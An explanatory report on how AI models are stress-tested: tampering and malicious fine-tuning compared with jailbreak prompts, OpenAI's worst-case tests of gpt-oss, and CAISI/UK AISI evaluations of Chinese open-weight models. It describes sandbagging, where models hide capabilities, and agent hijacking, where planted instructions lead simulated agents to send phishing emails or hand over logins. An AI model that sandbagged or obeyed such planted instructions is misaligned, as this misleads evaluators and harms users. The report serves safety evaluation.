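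Che and colleagues argue that the experiment understates the value of tampering. Their two strongest prompt attacks were very similar, with a correlation of 0.88, so each was an unusually good predictor of the other. A new kind of jailbreak may resemble neither, and a varied set of tests would then be more useful. This is plausible, but confirming it would require a further experiment. They also found that tampering did not consistently help predict the average success of prompt attacks, as opposed to the worst case.

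Tampering results predicted performance even less well across different tests of knowledge. Models that did well on the WMDP questions tended to do well on UK AISI's own evaluation of dangerous biology skills (*r* = 0.64). But once the researchers allowed for that correlation, most tampering results were of little use in predicting how a model would do on the UK AISI evaluation. Tampering can help anticipate new ways to extract the same knowledge, but it is a much poorer guide to a different dangerous skill.

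### Why a cautious estimate is not an upper bound

Fine-tuning usually did better than prompts, but this doesn't show that prompts can never do better than fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues make the stronger claim in passing, writing that fine-tuning attacks "establish an upper bound on the success rate of other adversarial evaluations". They cite an earlier workshop paper by Che, Casper and colleagues, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*. Their reason is that an attacker who can edit the weights has the most freedom.

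That is true of the best possible attack on the weights (*w* in the earlier notation), but an actual fine-tuning run gives only *s*, which an undiscovered prompt can exceed.

In the experiment, prompt attacks sometimes did better than changes to the model. A prompt attack beat fine-tuning on 1 of the 65 models, and the UK AISI attack did so on 5. On the original model, which is not one of the 65, the best prompt attack also did better than tampering. In the experiment on refusals, fine-tuning did better than the five standard prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. However, it generally did not do better than Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs that spreads a request over several turns of conversation.

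The Cascade result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use fine-tuning as an upper bound on what prompt attacks can achieve. Cascade used several turns, as a real customer could, while the other prompt attacks and the tampering attacks had only one. Tampering success still correlated with Cascade's success, so it gave some indication of which models were vulnerable, though nine models are too few to say how reliable that indication is. Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between tampering and the five standard attacks in the same nine models.

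The counts of 64 and 60 are also weaker evidence than they seem. The 65 models all descend from one small model, and most of them are successive snapshots from the same eight training runs. Neighbouring snapshots are likely to behave alike, so the models provide far fewer than 65 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers recognise this and do not treat their *p*-values as formal tests. A rate of 60 in 65 therefore does not mean there is a 92% chance that fine-tuning will cover the next jailbreak on a different, much larger model. Future attackers will also keep whichever prompts work best, whereas the UK AISI attack was a single method that happened to be available.

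A real upper bound needs a mathematical argument about every possible attack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives one for small changes to a prompt, such as replacing a word. The proof assumes that the attacker stays close to the original input, and that a changed input can do harm only if it alters the model's output. Under these assumptions, if nearly all small changes leave the output the same, few of them can be harmful. Jailbreaks can violate the first assumption by adding pages of unrelated text, so the proof does not apply to them.

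Stronger tampering brings an estimate closer to a true ceiling but makes it less informative. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), attacks that could freely alter the numbers representing each token of the prompt succeeded essentially every time, whatever the defence. The researchers could compare defences only by restricting the attacker to a fraction of those numbers, in one example 112 out of 3,584. A test that every model fails is cautious, but it cannot help a company or a regulator choose between two models.

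The results of Che and colleagues show a milder version of this problem. Averaged over the best snapshots of all eight unlearning methods, the best prompt attack reached about 0.32 and the best tampering attack about 0.61. The tampering estimate is cautious by a wide margin, and it can also put models in the wrong order. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning looks safer than representation rerouting under tampering attacks (0.57 against 0.66) but less safe under prompt attacks (0.34 against 0.28). A company that sells access only through an API could fairly object if a regulator used the tampering scores to decide which model it may offer.

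Measurements of prompt attacks are also unreliable, so they are not a firm standard for judging tampering. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models. Translating requests into less common languages appeared to work 96.0% of the time when a program looked for keywords in the response, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answer was harmful. Che and colleagues used the stricter kind of grader in their experiment on refusals. The number of attempts also affects the measured success rate. Nguyen and colleagues sent each harmful request 100 times unchanged, and even under the strict judge at least one attempt succeeded for half of the requests. A comparison that allows different numbers of attempts for tampering and prompt attacks could favour either one.

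Evaluators of a closed model should use tampering to decide what to investigate further. If a model scores near chance under every known jailbreak but does well after one step of fine-tuning, the evaluator has good reason to think that the dangerous knowledge is still present and that the company is relying on refusals, unlearning or filters to keep it from customers. The company should then test those protections harder and be ready to repair them. Evaluators should not report the fine-tuned score as what customers can obtain, and they should still search for jailbreaks if that score is low.

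### Capabilities that a model hides

In the experiments so far, researchers did not know for certain what knowledge remained in an unlearned model. Other studies avoid this uncertainty by deliberately hiding a capability in a model and checking whether evaluators can find it. The aim is to prepare for models that sandbag, either because a developer trained them to look weak or because they learned on their own to underperform in tests.

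Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password, and could compare the result with the model's performance when given the password. The password contains no information about the task, so better performance with it shows that the model already had the skill.

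Fine-tuning worked very well when the evaluators had good examples. For tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, a single correct demonstration was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a model learns much less from a single letter than from a full written solution. Training on one kind of problem often unlocked other kinds too, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

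If the demonstrations were often wrong, or if the locked model could not imitate them closely, performance stayed below the model's true level no matter how many demonstrations the evaluators supplied. When evaluators could recognise a good answer but not write one, reinforcement learning often recovered most of the skill, provided the examples it started from were not too bad.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) turned this into a contest on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team made five models, some of which hid a capability, and another team had to identify which ones did. Using prompts, transcripts and measurements of activations, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. Once it was allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on one correct demonstration of the task restored full performance in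 every model that was hiding a capability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding one.

For most risk evaluations, the score restored by training matters more than why the first score was low, because a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what it can do. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training as a short-term remedy for sandbagging. The training had to use the task being tested; demonstrations of other tasks did not work, and neither did training the model to stop refusing. An evaluator who fine-tunes away a model's refusals and then sees a low score on a biology test has not ruled out that the model is holding back.

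Other researchers have looked for methods that need fewer resources. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reports that adding random noise to models consistently improved their performance when they were prompted to do badly. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that steers a model's activations towards those it produces when it answers honestly. This requires about 40 pairs of honest and sandbagged responses, and an evaluator of an unfamiliar model may have no honest responses to use.

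Much of this work relies on a small number of artificial cases. Hofstätter and colleagues built a password-locked model and another whose hidden knowledge is harder to elicit, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reuses both. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for reasons of its own. They add that such a model might also adapt to resist the training meant to unlock it.

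Fine-tuning's need for good demonstrations is a more immediate difficulty. Evaluators can write correct answers to school mathematics problems and run code to see whether it works, but they cannot easily write a correct plan for a weapon that no specialist has yet designed, and they should not test one in a laboratory. Greenblatt and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people who write the demonstrations. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns almost exactly that level of ability.

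## OpenAI's test of gpt-oss under malicious fine-tuning

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It had first trained dangerous versions of the larger model to find out how much harm someone else could do with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* and call the method malicious fine-tuning. They all worked at OpenAI, and their results contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

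Developers had usually estimated the harm from an open-weight model by reporting how often it refused unsafe requests. Wallace and colleagues object that this covers only the model as released. In their tests, the released model refused to answer a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats, so it scored about 0%. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the expert baseline of roughly 20%.

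### The attacker and the training

OpenAI assumed the attacker would be a technically skilled team with strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. Such a team could retrain gpt-oss extensively but could not build a comparable model from scratch. To imitate this attacker, OpenAI used the training system it uses for its own reasoning models.

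This attacker is much more capable than the novice in OpenAI's threshold. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model has High capability in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A novice could not carry out this training, but could download a copy that a more capable group had retrained and published. It therefore makes sense to test how much a model modified by a strong attacker would help a novice.

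OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks. OpenAI then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. It left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that the framework tracks, because the model was far below the framework's High capability level and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

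### Results in biology

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while reasoning, answer specialist questions, and find mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI emphasised web browsing because its earlier work had found that browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests.

The researchers compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to approximate what an attacker might get by jailbreaking the ordinary version.

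| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the most common expert answer, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
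| ProtocolQA (mistakes in published procedures) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench (mistakes in unpublished procedures) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 comes from a near-final version of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers the release version and reports the highest score for o3 on that test too.

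SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also questioned the model by hand and, according to OpenAI, found it less reliable and less thorough than o3.

### Results in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where a player breaks into a program or system to find a hidden string of text. The model could use a terminal and a web browser, but the researchers blocked sites that contained solutions. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

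The fine-tuned model did only slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, and the difference was within the margin of error. It scored three percentage points below o3 in OpenAI's figures for the release version, where a challenge counts as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

Wallace and colleagues think the methods that had worked in biology could add little on the security tasks. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals changed nothing. The fine-tuned model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time. The model usually failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools, or abandoned promising approaches too soon, rather than because it lacked knowledge of security.

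The team also tried training the model on successful solutions from a stronger model, and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. Nothing added more than four points. To estimate what an attacker could gain by trying repeatedly, they fitted a curve:

***P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ, where *m* = *k*ᵅ**

- *P* = the share of challenges solved at least once in *k* attempts
- *p* = the chance of success in one attempt
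- α = how independent the attempts are

If α is 1, every attempt counts in full. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts count as only 10 independent ones, because the model tends to fail in the same way each time. The fitted curve implies that the model would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges, though the researchers call this estimate naive. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

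In a harder test, the model had to plan and complete a whole attack in five simulated computer networks. Every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. This is good evidence that they all lacked an important skill, but it can't show whether gpt-oss was closer to acquiring it than the others.

### Two arguments for release

OpenAI mainly argued that the absolute risk of fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High, because the model generally performed no better than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High in either area.

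This argument depends on how well OpenAI fine-tuned the model. OpenAI measured *s*, the best result its own modifications produced, but the conclusion has to hold for *w*, the best result the assumed attacker could achieve. The argument also depends on how well the tests predict what a novice could do with the model's help.

Finally, o3 has to be a safe point of comparison. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's method, describes o3 as close to the High threshold because it had beaten the expert baseline in three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. Much of the conclusion about biology therefore depended on the models' weakness at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. TroubleshootingBench, a new test of the same general skill, confirmed that weakness. But by the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating another of its products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

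The other argument was that gpt-oss posed little marginal risk, because people could already download models that were about as useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues gave this more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could not intervene effectively once the weights were public. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little biological capability without significantly advancing what open models could do.

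The comparison was uneven, mostly in ways that would overstate how much gpt-oss added to the capabilities of existing open models. OpenAI used jailbreaks when the rival models refused, but did not fine-tune them or give them the same browsing tools, so their worst-case scores were probably too low. To partly correct for this, the researchers included Perplexity Deep Research, a product apparently built by adding web browsing to a DeepSeek model.

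The marginal-risk argument also requires that models with equal scores be equally useful. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that models could differ in how easy they are to fine-tune or run, or in how often they invent facts. Ease of use may matter because gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. In addition, even the original gpt-oss clearly outperformed the other open models on TroubleshootingBench, one of the two tests of the skill that had kept o3 below the threshold.

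The two arguments can fail separately. If gpt-oss is below High even after fine-tuning, OpenAI can defend the release without comparing it to other models. If it is above High, OpenAI would have to use the marginal-risk argument to justify publishing a dangerous model on the grounds that others had done so. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on that argument alone, because small increases in risk from successive releases can add up.

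### How the arguments age

The weights of gpt-oss have not changed since August 2025, but *w* can still rise. Attackers may get better search tools, software that divides long tasks among several copies of a model, or cheaper training methods. Several failures in the cyber tests look like problems that better software around the model could reduce. OpenAI used o3 to create some of its biology training data, and an attacker can now use a newer model. That might not help, because training on a stronger model's solutions did not help in cybersecurity.

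The marginal-risk argument, by contrast, tends to become easier to make over time. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the testing, and OpenAI found in further tests that they were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss, which strengthened the case for release even though gpt-oss had not changed.

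The two arguments can lead to different conclusions, as an example with invented scores shows. Suppose the threshold is 60, and at release fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 50 and the best existing open model scores 48. Two years later, better tools have raised gpt-oss to 62, but a newer open model scores 75. Leaving gpt-oss online now adds almost nothing to the risk, so the marginal-risk argument looks stronger than it did at release. But the absolute argument has failed, because gpt-oss is now one of two publicly available models above the threshold.

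A developer therefore needs a safety margin before publishing weights, but OpenAI has not disclosed how far gpt-oss was below the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach that threshold if progress continues at a similar pace, and that developers will then need new protections to keep releasing models safely.

### Whether a determined attacker could do better

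A budget of over a million dollars seems generous for a criminal group, but it excludes some realistic scenarios. METR points out that a biology company could spend much more to retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and then publish the improved weights, which a malicious user could use without paying for the training. OpenAI's threat model did not cover this scenario, and METR was not asked to assess it.

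The test may have been limited more by data than by money. Wallace and colleagues describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete. For instance, the cyber set had plenty of cryptography puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Their software for running the models was also basic, and other researchers have got better results by having one model plan and delegate work to other models.

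OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's original training data to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and had cut several biology datasets by about half. An attacker might try to restore this knowledge. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in the same way, and found similar results in biology. They suggest that an attacker may not gain much quickly by adding biology data. But the comparison mainly shows the effect of halving ordinary biology data, which may differ considerably from the effect of restoring the filtered documents. They accept that restoring those documents could raise the model's capability further.

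The benchmarks are another weak point. Most test harmless tasks that resemble steps in an attack, and none put a novice in a laboratory. A model that scores below experts could still help a novice correct a basic mistake, and a high score doesn't show that the model would be much use to someone who can't handle the equipment. gpt-oss also works only with text, so it can't examine a photograph of a failed experiment. The simulated networks were simpler than a real company's. These limitations bias the results in different directions, so it is hard to say whether the tests overstated or understated the risk.

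### What outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI invited METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It says it asked for a review rather than an independent replication of the fine-tuning because the training took so many resources. The reviewers read a draft of the study, details of the training data and results from an earlier trial on o4-mini.

They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. METR made 17 of the 22. By its own count OpenAI implemented eight of them, though it notes that OpenAI's figure is nine. METR considered six urgent:

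| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Corrected a version that had overestimated performance, and retested all the models |
| Train on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added procedures containing deliberate mistakes |
| Show how scores change with more computing time per question | Published this for one biology test, where extra computing did not help |
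| State what resources the attacker has | Added a description of the threat model |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Publish clear criteria for High, with reasons | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but did not publish the criteria |

These changes improved the test. The new training data addressed the skill that mattered most to the conclusion, and the model still fell short of the experts. OpenAI rejected a proposal to strengthen elicitation in all its evaluations by choosing the best of several answers, because it expected little benefit based on partial experiments.

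The last recommendation in the table matters most for judging the decision. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for High in biology before testing, but didn't disclose or explain them, or say how it had recorded them in advance. It described the final decision as "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and available safeguards. Readers can therefore see that fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than o3 on most tests, but not what score would have stopped the release. METR suggests that developers either publish fixed thresholds or share them with outside reviewers before testing.

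The reviewers' independence was also limited. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR's discussion of the criteria for High originally mentioned differences between the published study and an earlier draft. OpenAI, which considers such drafts confidential, asked METR to remove the reference, and METR did. METR says its conclusions did not change.

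OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The outside experts improved the measurements, but OpenAI alone decided what the results meant for the release, in which it had an obvious interest.

### Which developers report such tests

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. They had reviewed the documentation for 16 models, and only OpenAI's mentioned tampering tests. Ten were language models released in 2025, each the most downloaded from its organisation: gpt-oss, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Nemotron-Nano, Granite 3.3, Phi-4, EXAONE-Deep, Llada-8B and GLM-4.5. The other six generated images or video.

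The survey supports Casper and colleagues' claim but cannot fully establish it. They chose the language models by popularity, so the list includes some small models and omits Kimi K2, which OpenAI thought capable enough to use as a comparison. They also caution that a developer may have run tests without mentioning them.

The list of language models ends in October 2025, before Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Muse Glimmer, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large 4, so it does not show whether their developers tested them under fine-tuning. The claim that gpt-oss is the only model whose developer ran such a test is therefore safest if limited to 2025.

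Casper and colleagues worry that without common tests of this kind, developers will miss dangerous capabilities or add safeguards that only look good in ordinary evaluations. Cost partly explains why some developers report no such tests, since few can match OpenAI's training system. But most of gpt-oss's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Che and colleagues' experiments suggest that a few training steps can undo a safeguard, so a developer with a small budget could probably run a useful part of the test.

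## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's weights without saying how it tested the model, a government institute can download it and run its own tests. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, does this. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. By October 2026, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, but its 2025 and summer 2026 reports on Chinese models carry the old name. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI, or UK AISI) has tracked models' cyber capabilities since 2023.

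Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models that the two institutes tested in 2026. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use such models widely, though much of that use is hard to track.

### From DeepSeek R1 to DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

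In CAISI's security tests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely to follow instructions planted by an attacker to divert them from the user's task, an attack known as agent hijacking. In simulations, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails or handed over login details.

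Hijacking harms honest users, such as a company whose AI assistant reads an email containing hidden malicious instructions. The company probably runs the model as published, so testing the unmodified model fits this threat well. The jailbreak figures concern people who want the model's help with something harmful. Even a low figure means little if they have the weights, because they can modify the model.

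Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Although CAISI is under Lutnick, it later reported a result on cost that favored a Chinese model. In 2025, it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American model, but in May 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). It had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

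Between those two reports, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model scored 50.5% on one cyber benchmark, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek V3.1. On another, it and DeepSeek V3.1 both scored 40.0%, while OpenAI's gpt-oss scored 49.5%. CAISI published results on the model's capabilities and political censorship, but none on refusals or jailbreaks.

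Evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro showed how much results depend on the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek's own figures put the model level with American models about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions (90% against 96%), but far behind it on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language (44% against 78%). Developers can choose which public benchmarks to report, and questions from those benchmarks can end up in training data. A private test avoids both problems, but outsiders cannot check it.

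DeepSeek later commissioned its own outside evaluation. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on them.

### GLM-5.2 and the choice of what to switch off

Z.ai, another Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, concludes that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time.

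CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. It used a version with weights rounded to eight bits, which appears to be the version Z.ai offers to customers. To check that rounding or a configuration error had not weakened the model, CAISI reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported on two benchmarks.

For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models without their system-level safeguards, so that filters would not hide what the models could do. Every model kept the refusals its developer had trained into it. CAISI did not test any "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to remove refusals.

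For the security and safeguard tests, it used the American models with their filters on, as the public gets them. It added no filters to GLM-5.2 or the other Chinese models, because someone who runs the weights at home would have none.

| Capability test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits for browser flaws) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
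| CTF-Archive-Diamond (capture-the-flag challenges) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests how well AI models can exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 flags per flaw, ranging from simple steps such as reproducing a crash to the most serious, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

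Across its cyber tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

### What the refusals reveal in cyber and biology

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious cyber requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. Jailbreaks also tended to make its answers less detailed, so a count of successful jailbreaks would have overstated how much help an attacker got.

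On ten ExploitBench tasks, however, GLM-5.2 never refused to work on an exploit, over as many as 300 messages per task. It responded differently because ExploitBench tasks do not mention a criminal purpose. A model that always refused would be of little use to security engineers, who build exploits to prove that a flaw needs fixing, but a criminal can make the same request without stating a motive.

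If the model didn't refuse those ten tasks, removing refusals would probably not raise its 21.4% capability score much. The same was true of gpt-oss, which never refused OpenAI's security challenges. Further training in writing exploits might still raise the score, but CAISI did not try it.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. The American models had their filters on, so the result compares what a downloader gets from GLM-5.2 with what a customer gets from a filtered service. It doesn't show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less than American developers trained theirs to.

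The biology benchmark also measured compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong protocol could score as well as a correct one. CAISI reported no test of whether GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon, the main subject of OpenAI's biology tests on gpt-oss. A chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI developed with the renamed centre does score accuracy. According to FedScoop, about 30 models averaged roughly 50% on it, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even questions they had identified as having a possible harmful use.

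CAISI describes its safeguard results as "a lower bound" because they measure how easy it is to misuse the model by prompting alone. In the earlier notation, CAISI measured *t* rather than *w*.

CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers, so it could also have tested an abliterated copy to measure how much more the model answers without its refusals. In biology, where the ordinary model refused some questions, that measurement would have been more relevant to someone who downloads the model than its resistance to public jailbreaks.

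The hijacking results don't have this weakness, because the victim is the person running the model. None of 31 public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. It also held out longer against an automated search for new attacks than other open-weight models did, though not as long as the American closed models. This is reassuring for a business using it as an email assistant, but the House Homeland Security Committee warned in November 2026 that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

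### Kimi K3's partial and complete attacks

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They ran only selected cyber tests because of how they had to host the model.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
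| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| Flaws on which it achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in a simulated network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institutes did not name these models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The institutes had again switched off the American models' system-level safeguards.

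The simulated attack, called The Last Ones, takes place on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens. Four closed models had completed it in earlier tests, and the two most reliable had succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts.

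One run that reached step 32 raised Kimi K3's average to 17 steps. The other nine must have averaged about 15, so the overall average does not mean that the model usually gets halfway. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so the second half of the attack is harder than the first.

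Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

A real network might be much harder to attack. The simulation had no defenders or defensive software, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and the designers had built in a route to the goal. The institutes are also less certain of their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability than of those for other models, because they based it on ExploitBench alone.

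Kimi K3's training did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests, so its score on these tasks, like GLM-5.2's, probably reflects its ability rather than its willingness.

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' offensive security skills, reached broadly similar conclusions with its own tasks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes its tests of a self-hosted copy of the model. Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, the company's set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of them. Kimi K3 solved nothing in FrontierCyber, which requires finding new vulnerabilities in real targets.

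Both evaluations put Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 on long attacks and behind the best closed models, but they suggest different reasons for the remaining gap. Irregular thinks the gap has less to do with basic security knowledge than with working reliably over long periods. On ExploitBench, though, Kimi K3 also failed at the most advanced stage of building a single exploit, which looks more like a missing specialist skill. Irregular does not report how many attempts the model needed, so its result cannot be compared with the one success in ten.

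The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may lack this skill because Moonshot trained it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model, as Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those answers would see few examples of that work. This would explain why Kimi K3 was stronger on general benchmarks than in cyber, but Moonshot could also have chosen to spend less effort on exploit training.

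### How the set-up changes a score

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report of 8 July and 24.4% in the joint report about two weeks later. Neither report explains the difference. CAISI gives the first score a margin of 0.9 points either way. If the second had a similar margin, chance alone would not often produce a three-point gap.

The set-up may have changed between the two reports. For the first, CAISI wrote its own version of ExploitBench, adjusted its agent software (the program that lets a model use tools) to resemble the public one, and allowed 300 messages per task. The joint report doesn't give a message limit, so readers can't tell whether that changed. The American scores moved even more, from 57.2% for the best model in the first report to an average of 76.2% for the leading models in the second. The institutes may have used newer models, a different set-up or both,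 so comparing scores within one report is safer than comparing them across the two.

A short prompt can also change a model's ranking. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without this prompt, scores were 5 to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on one of these tests, second of the five models CAISI compared, and a drop of 5% would have put it last.

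CAISI limits how much an agent can read and write, measured in weighted tokens. Text the model writes counts in full, new text it reads counts at 23%, and all the text it reads, including repeats, counts a further 2%. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens and reads 1 million new ones, and its reading totals 20 million because it rereads its history at every step. It uses 930,000 weighted tokens (300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000), just within CAISI's limit of 1 million for PortBench. An agent that needed more would fail the task even if it was on the right track. CAISI says its limits are probably one reason its scores on another software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators'.

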